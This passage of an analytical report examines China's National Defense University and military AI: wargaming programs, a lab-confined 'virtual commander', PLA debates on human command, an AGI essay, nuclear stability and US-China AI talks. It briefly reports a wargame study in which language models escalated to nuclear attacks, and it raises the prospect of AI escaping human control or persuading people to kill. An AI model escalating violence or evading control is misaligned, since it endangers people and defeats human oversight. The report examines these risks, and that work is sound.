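Ideas also flowed the other way. The review by Yin and colleagues, funded by a civilian science foundation, cites Hu's account of what makes wargaming hard and presents the research as a way to give commanders a range of complete strategies. Their institute also runs a website where wargame programs compete, including one from the PLA's Information Engineering University and one from an Armed Police academy. National contests now attract students from civilian universities, and Chang argues that the organizers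 collect the students' unorthodox moves as training data for AI.

Private companies have since joined this work. One, U-Tenet, sells a "decision-making brain" for operational planning and has a database of more than a million military documents, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025). The same article reports that NDU researchers consider large language models pivotal to military operations because the models could speed up intelligence analysis, write code and help develop weapons. Civilian companies make China's best language models, so the uses these researchers want depend on military-civil fusion, whether or not they use the term.

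Fusion also makes it easy to credit NDU with other people's work. The two well-known Chinese wargaming AIs, Prophet and "War Skull", are not NDU programs. War Skull comes from the National University of Defense Technology.

### A commander confined to the laboratory

The "virtual commander" belongs to NDU. A team at its Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing, disclosed it in a peer-reviewed Chinese journal in May 2024. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* brought it to a wider public the next month in the South China Morning Post. The article described a program that imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including the flaws.

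Imitating the flaws makes sense if the aim is a realistic game. Officers might learn to notice and exploit a weakness by playing an overcautious or overconfident opponent, whereas a perfect one would teach them to fight an enemy that doesn't exist. This is close to what Hu had called the hard part of wargaming. AlphaWar, another program from Prophet's institute, had already passed a Turing test against professional players in 2020, meaning they couldn't reliably tell it from a human.

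Jia's team gave the program supreme command in large simulations involving all branches of the PLA. A senior officer normally has to fill that role, but senior officers have little time to repeat the same campaign hundreds of times. With the program in command, researchers can run a plan repeatedly and change one thing at a time. The program also learns from the simulations.

The headline calls it the world's first AI commander, which is doubtful. China Brief noted that in April 2018 China's main rocket design academy had held a contest in which its own "AI commander program", Xiao Yi, reportedly beat human players six to two. Jia's work seems to be new in the scale of its simulation and its deliberate copying of a human personality.

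"Cage" is also a dramatic word for keeping the program in the laboratory. Chen explains the confinement by the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. Drones and robotic dogs at the front have more freedom to move and fire, but humans keep command at headquarters. The reason for the confinement is therefore political, and it doesn't imply that the program tried to get out or that Jia's team feared it would.

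The work shows that software can take the top role in a joint simulation and keep the game going. To show that the program commands well, researchers would still have to test it against good human commanders on scenarios it had never seen, and then check the simulation against real operations. A program that learns only from simulated wars will also learn the simulation's mistakes, and may come to rely on them.

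By 2026 the college was training officers with a more modest system, an "intelligent decision-support system" that it had built itself. In June Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, described a drill there in which trainees used the system to respond to a surprise attack by a blue force. They drew on a database of tactics and, according to the newspaper, got from reconnaissance reports to a command decision "very quickly." The article celebrates the college and gives no more precise measure of speed, so it is evidence that officers use the system but hardly any evidence that they decide better with it. In this use of AI in NDU's teaching, the system helps to find and compare options while the officer decides, which is much closer to the PLA's public position on command.

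### Who decides

PLA Daily has often stated that position. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number that explicitly reserved the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the newspaper has kept making the point largely in proportion to its coverage, even as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

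The usual argument against letting a machine hold command is that only a person can bear the risks of war and answer for a decision. Improvements in AI don't weaken this argument, but it establishes only who must answer for a decision. An officer can be fully responsible for a plan that a machine wrote and the officer barely read.

Creativity is a less secure basis for dividing work between humans and machines. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (November 2026), PLA Daily writers Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng left strategic judgment, the weighing of values and creative thinking to humans, and calculation to machines. Yet they also expect the machine sometimes to contradict a commander's intuition completely or propose a plan the commander had never considered, and they welcome this because it breaks mental habits. This capacity to surprise was also much of what had impressed the PLA about AlphaGo,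 and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines only calculate.

Programs that learn from data are also hard to interpret, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, whereas officers could inspect the formulas in Hu's game. If a neural network recommends leaving a port undefended, the staff may not be able to tell whether the idea is brilliant or the result of a malfunction. That is a good reason to keep a human in charge, but it also leaves the human with little basis for overruling the machine except instinct, which the machine is supposed to correct.

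Time pressure makes all of this worse. Some of the PLA thinkers in Kania's 2017 article expected humans in the decision loop to become a liability once combat reached machine speed. Zhang and Meng advise commanders to stop looking for the best plan and pick a good enough one from a list that the machine has scored for odds and costs. The commander still chooses, but only from plans the software has listed. According to Defense One, the arms maker Norinco has shown a strike system that goes further, finding targets and planning attacks with almost no human involvement except in the order to fire. Whether that order amounts to human control depends on how long the officer has to think and what else they can see.

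The pressure varies by level of command. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act, but a commander deciding whether to land an army on an island has days or weeks. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, finds that the PLA wants centralized command at the strategic level and values initiative from commanders on a confused battlefield. The case for handing decisions to machines is strongest near the bottom of the command structure and weakest for the role that Jia's virtual commander plays.

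The PLA insists that experienced commanders are irreplaceable, but Xi is removing them. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and his career was in discipline inspection.

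Lim suspects that Xi is betting on AI to make up for the loss, and draws on a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul. After studying thousands of the PLA's procurement requests, they concluded that the leadership may want decision-support systems to compensate for weak officers. The purchases are real, but the motive is an inference, and Xi could want the same software even if the officer corps were strong. The purge does not break the rule that a human must decide, since Xi and the purged generals' replacements are all human. But it weakens the reason for the rule, because an inexperienced commander has less to add to the machine's advice.

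The purge may also damage the advice itself. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that their units are ready and their exercises went well. New disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against fabricated training results, so the Commission knows about the problem. Lim found many PLA Daily articles on bad data in AI, but none that connected it to false reporting under political pressure. An editor could hardly print such an article, so the absence of one doesn't show that officers have missed the connection. Systems that work from radar or sonar data are fairly safe from false reports, but a tactics database like the one in Shijiazhuang is vulnerable to the extent that it relies on exercise reports. The purge may also leave fewer experienced commanders for a program to imitate.

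### From the game to the battlefield

Even with honest data, winning a wargame would still be different from winning a war. Some of the learning experiments that Yin and colleagues describe were tiny, including one in which two tanks fought two tanks. They also list things that disrupt a trained program, such as a ruined bridge, bad weather, low morale or reinforcements that weren't in the scenario, and note that few researchers had studied how to cope with them.

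They submitted their review in 2021, and AI has since improved enough that some of the technical obstacles they described may be gone. But a stronger AI player doesn't make the wargame more realistic. If the rules set a Chinese missile's hit rate too high, a better program will exploit the error more and recommend an attack that depends on it. Chang, who usually takes Chinese systems very seriously, also thinks the PLA's lack of combat data may leave its models fitted to imaginary battles.

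A real enemy would try to cause this kind of failure, and unlike the human teams at a contest, it would not have to accept the map, the rules or the list of units. Chang advises Taiwan's navy to feed Chinese AI false heat, sound and radio signals so that it misjudges where the navy's ships are.

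## Advanced AI, nuclear deterrence and talks with the United States

In January 2025, Hu Xiaofeng, the designer of NDU's wargames, and Rong Ming, a colleague at the university's Joint Operations College, published a full-page article in PLA Daily titled "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考). The newspaper's editors described AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as intelligence on a par with a human's. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a less radical idea that suits plans for factories and offices. Rong and Hu almost certainly mean human-level AI, because they give the Chinese term once and then switch to the English abbreviation.

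### The argument about AGI

Rong and Hu start with the objection that AI is merely an "enabling" technology. On this view, large AI models make existing weapons smarter but bring no military revolution, and excitement about them will fade as it did over cyberweapons. Rong and Hu reply that AGI would react faster and know more than any human, and would speed up science and technology as a whole.

The point about science is stronger, because faster research could produce weapons an enemy hasn't planned for, whereas a good targeting program improves missiles the enemy already knows about. But Rong and Hu don't discuss how long an army would need to test and build such weapons. They also list what militaries already do with AI, from intelligence analysis to logistics, and say that "enabling" is too weak a word for it. But the word seems accurate for helping a staff read reports and move supplies.

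Rong and Hu also consider whether AGI would make wars rarer. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, and AGI might correct such mistakes. Rong and Hu accept that it would prevent many miscalculations, but say that some wars have other causes. They also argue that AGI, being opaque and unfamiliar, would create an "artificial intelligence fog" of its own and could make leaders so confident that they gamble.

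This is the strongest part of the article, and Rong and Hu could have taken it further. By Blainey's logic, peace depends on both sides roughly agreeing on who would win. Two secret systems with different data might give each government a precise forecast of its own victory. If only one government had such a system, it might correctly conclude that it could win, and attack for that reason.

AGI could also give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Fast swarms of autonomous weapons would be hard to stop, so a state that waited might lose the forces it needed to fight back. Striking first would therefore be the best defense for both sides. This reasoning holds if AGI favors the attacker, but Rong and Hu assert this without supporting it. The same speed could help a defender find and shoot down a swarm, and a leader who doesn't know how an untested weapon will perform has some reason to wait.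 Rong and Hu are more convincing about accidents. AGI would spread more easily than nuclear weapons and fit into many kinds of arms, so states that have fallen behind may field it before it works properly.

They argue that AGI deters much less if a state does not give it the authority to fire, but that granting this authority lets a machine with no stake in human life decide who dies. The first claim is too broad. Requiring a human to approve every shot would slow down a defense against a swarm, but a nuclear power whose missiles can survive an attack does not need a machine to make its threat to retaliate believable.

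To support the second half, they cite a wargame study in which large language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral starting position. They credit the study to Cornell University, but the researchers worked at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution. All five models tended to escalate, which was a good reason to keep them away from command. However, the study dates from 2024 and can't show how later models behave.

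Rong and Hu also ask whether humans could control a machine that surpasses them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They leave the question open, yet later insist that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" to human values, because people might misuse it on impulse and because it picks up bias from its human trainers. Neither reason addresses Hinton's point. Human impulsiveness is a weak argument for human control, and although bias is a reason to have someone check the machine, that person might not understand it or be able to stop it.

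They borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that a machine fluent in language would not need killer robots, because it could persuade people to pull the trigger. This gives AI an active role in the cognitive domain, which it lacks in the 2020 textbook's account of political work. They still think the essence of war would not change, because one side would be forcing its will on the other even if no soldier bled.

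They still want the PLA to embrace AGI boldly while supervising it closely, and to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with it. Such preparation is in tension with their fear of a race to strike first, because a rival can't easily tell whether the PLA is preparing to defend against an attack or to launch one.

### Two scholars or the PLA?

PLA Daily ran the article in its long-standing column on intelligentized warfare, with an afterword warning readers not to underestimate technology's long-term effects. The article led to no visible debate. In 2025 and 2026, PLA writers focused more on practical matters, such as how to use the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and what software to buy.

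Chinese policy also contains little about AGI. China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept, according to an essay by Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in the Tsinghua University collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Lu thinks China is pursuing general abilities by spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on making the best models more powerful.

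Other NDU authors seem closer to the views Rong and Hu were arguing against. The NDU researchers cited by Defense One, for example, valued language models as tools for staff officers and engineers. Rong and Hu's article is good evidence that two well-placed scholars took loss of control seriously by early 2025 and that the military's newspaper was willing to print their concerns, but it doesn't show that the Central Military Commission shares them.

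### Zhu Chenghu's nuclear threat

An NDU officer's words can be far from policy. In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a major general and a dean at the university, told foreign journalists that if the Americans fired missiles and precision-guided weapons at Chinese territory in a war over Taiwan, China would have to respond with nuclear weapons. He counted Chinese warships and aircraft as territory. He said China was prepared to lose every city east of Xi'an, and the Americans would have to expect to lose hundreds of theirs. Zhu added that he was giving his own view.

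That view contradicted China's promise since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The US State Department called the remarks irresponsible. China's foreign ministry said Zhu had spoken for himself, and within days the foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, repeated that China would not use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. NDU reportedly gave Zhu a demerit that blocked his promotion for a year.

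Zhu's threat was therefore not declared policy, despite his rank. The mild penalty made some foreigners suspect that the leadership was happy for Americans to hear the threat, but a government that was merely embarrassed and wanted to avoid a public fight with a general might also have punished him lightly. Rong and Hu's article is harder to compare with official policy because China has no public doctrine on AGI. The government's silence about the article is therefore weak evidence of whether it agrees.

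### AI and nuclear stability

NDU scholars seem to have published little on how AI would affect nuclear command. Rong and Hu use nuclear weapons mainly as a comparison and don't discuss China's own warning systems or launch procedures. The 2020 textbook's passages on nuclear weapons cover the size and use of the arsenal.

Qi Haotian, a civilian scholar at Peking University, goes further in the Tsinghua collection, describing how AI could weaken deterrence between nuclear powers. Better reconnaissance might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side would then doubt that enough of its weapons could survive an attack, and might feel pressure to use them before losing them. Rong and Hu make a similar argument about striking first, but Qi identifies better reconnaissance as the ability that would make a first strike attractive. Qi's remedies include a mutual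 promise of no first use, which would help only if each government still believed the other's promise in a crisis.

Qi also recognizes that leaving the launch decision to a human solves only part of the problem, because many parts of the systems that collect and sort information for that person will use AI. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries review deployment and decision-making step by step and agree on where AI is too dangerous to use.

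The hardest cases are probably systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson published an exchange with Sun, his colleague Xiao Qian and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief. Sun notes that these systems include some missiles, bombers and satellite links, and that separating the two missions is often impossible. Kahl proposes that each country promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. The PLA would find that promise hard to keep if it began a war by crashing the enemy's networks, as its theory of system-of-systems confrontation recommends. If a satellite carries orders for both kinds of weapon, an attack on it that Chinese planners meant as conventional could look to Washington like the start of a nuclear one.

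### Autonomous weapons

China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly, as ones that are lethal, operate without human control for an entire task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and on a strict reading, one with an off switch would fall outside the definition. The ban would still allow most of the swarms and missile defenses that PLA authors write about.

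China has asked states, in a later position paper and in UN debates, to use military AI prudently, keep it under human control and avoid an arms race. Qi argues that this is close in spirit to the American position, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of some autonomous weapons. Both positions also leave each military to decide much of what they mean in practice. China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document that many governments backed in Seoul the next year.

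There is no documented NDU role in any of these positions. The PLA presumably has a say in what China's diplomats may offer, but its input could come through the Commission's own staff.

### From campus visits to Track II

NDU's most obvious American partner is US NDU. The two universities have exchanged delegations on and off for decades, and new American generals and admirals have visited China as part of a US NDU course. These visits depend on the wider military relationship, which has broken down repeatedly. Washington cut contacts after the Tiananmen killings in 1989. Beijing cut them after American bombs hit its Belgrade embassy in 1999, and again in 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart them, but those talks were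 for commanders and defense officials. It is unclear when the two universities last held a formal exchange, or whether they have resumed regular ones.

A 1999 US law also limits what such visits can achieve by forbidding military contacts that would inappropriately expose the PLA to American methods in areas such as nuclear operations, reconnaissance and joint combat. An NDU professor's questions about how American commanders use AI would cover much of what the law protects.

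*Track II dialogues*, unofficial meetings of experts and former officials, have more freedom. Governments have "total deniability" about the results, as participant R. David Edelman puts it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The best-known one on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua center. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started it. The teams held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, usually in third countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

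Xiao and Zhu (2024) explain in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the talks were unofficial, but the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. The teams discussed how AI-enabled weapons identify targets, what data they learn from and how they could comply with the laws of war. Because there were few real cases, the teams invented scenarios, including autonomous weapons in space and language models that advise commanders in battle.

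The Chinese and American teams also compiled a glossary. Xiao and Zhu write that the two sides reached consensus on 25 terms but still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The consensus may be limited, because according to Brookings, the teams handled the first six terms by comparing definitions their governments' agencies had published and did not try to write common ones. Such comparisons can prevent misunderstandings, but the two governments would need a common definition of "autonomous weapon" to agree on a ban.

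The published accounts do not show that any NDU scholar took part. The Chinese participants they name, including Fu, Xiao, Sun and Dong Ting, are all connected to Tsinghua, but none of the accounts gives a full list. Brookings (2025) described consistent teams of experts on AI and national security, and China-US Focus observed that most participants in such AI dialogues were foreign policy and military professionals. A retired NDU officer could have been among them, or an NDU scholar could have read the reports sent to the government.

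Participants in another, apparently separate, series of talks met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* names no Chinese participant, so it doesn't settle whether NDU was involved either, but it gives the best description of what can be learned from these talks. In the scenario for one exercise, an algorithm's error killed a pilot from the other country, and the participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident. The Americans used this to argue that broad principles weren't enough, and that the two militaries needed standards for testing AI-enabled weapons and investigating their failures. In another discussion, a Chinese official suggested that a 75 percent safety level would do, and the Americans weren't sure that he was joking.

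### What the two governments have agreed

In April 2024 the Brookings team reported that both sides of its dialogue thought humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima that November. The dialogue may well have made it easier for Beijing to agree, but it was not the source of the idea, since the United States had adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022. The leaders' statement does not cover the sensors and analysis that inform the decision, where Qi sees much of the danger, and it has no means of verification.

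The official talks on AI went less smoothly. The governments met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new government dialogue.

Trade officials led the AI talks between China and the United States. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade in New York on September 20, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. During Xi's state visit later that week, the governments agreed to hold another round in November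 and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the subject as the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Military AI had no clear place on the agenda. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November round to cover how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how to involve other countries. Its example of an incident was a model escaping control, which is close to what worried Rong and Hu, but it did not mention weapons. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was a suitable framework. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he cited a lack of data and different perceptions of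 risk, and said he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On November 20 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This is the American account, and the agreement it describes covers much more than nuclear weapons. Human involvement is a weaker requirement than human control, but requiring it in every decision may still be more than either military wants. Yuan Yun's group at the Academy of Military Science would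 let machines command air and missile defense, and American warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.
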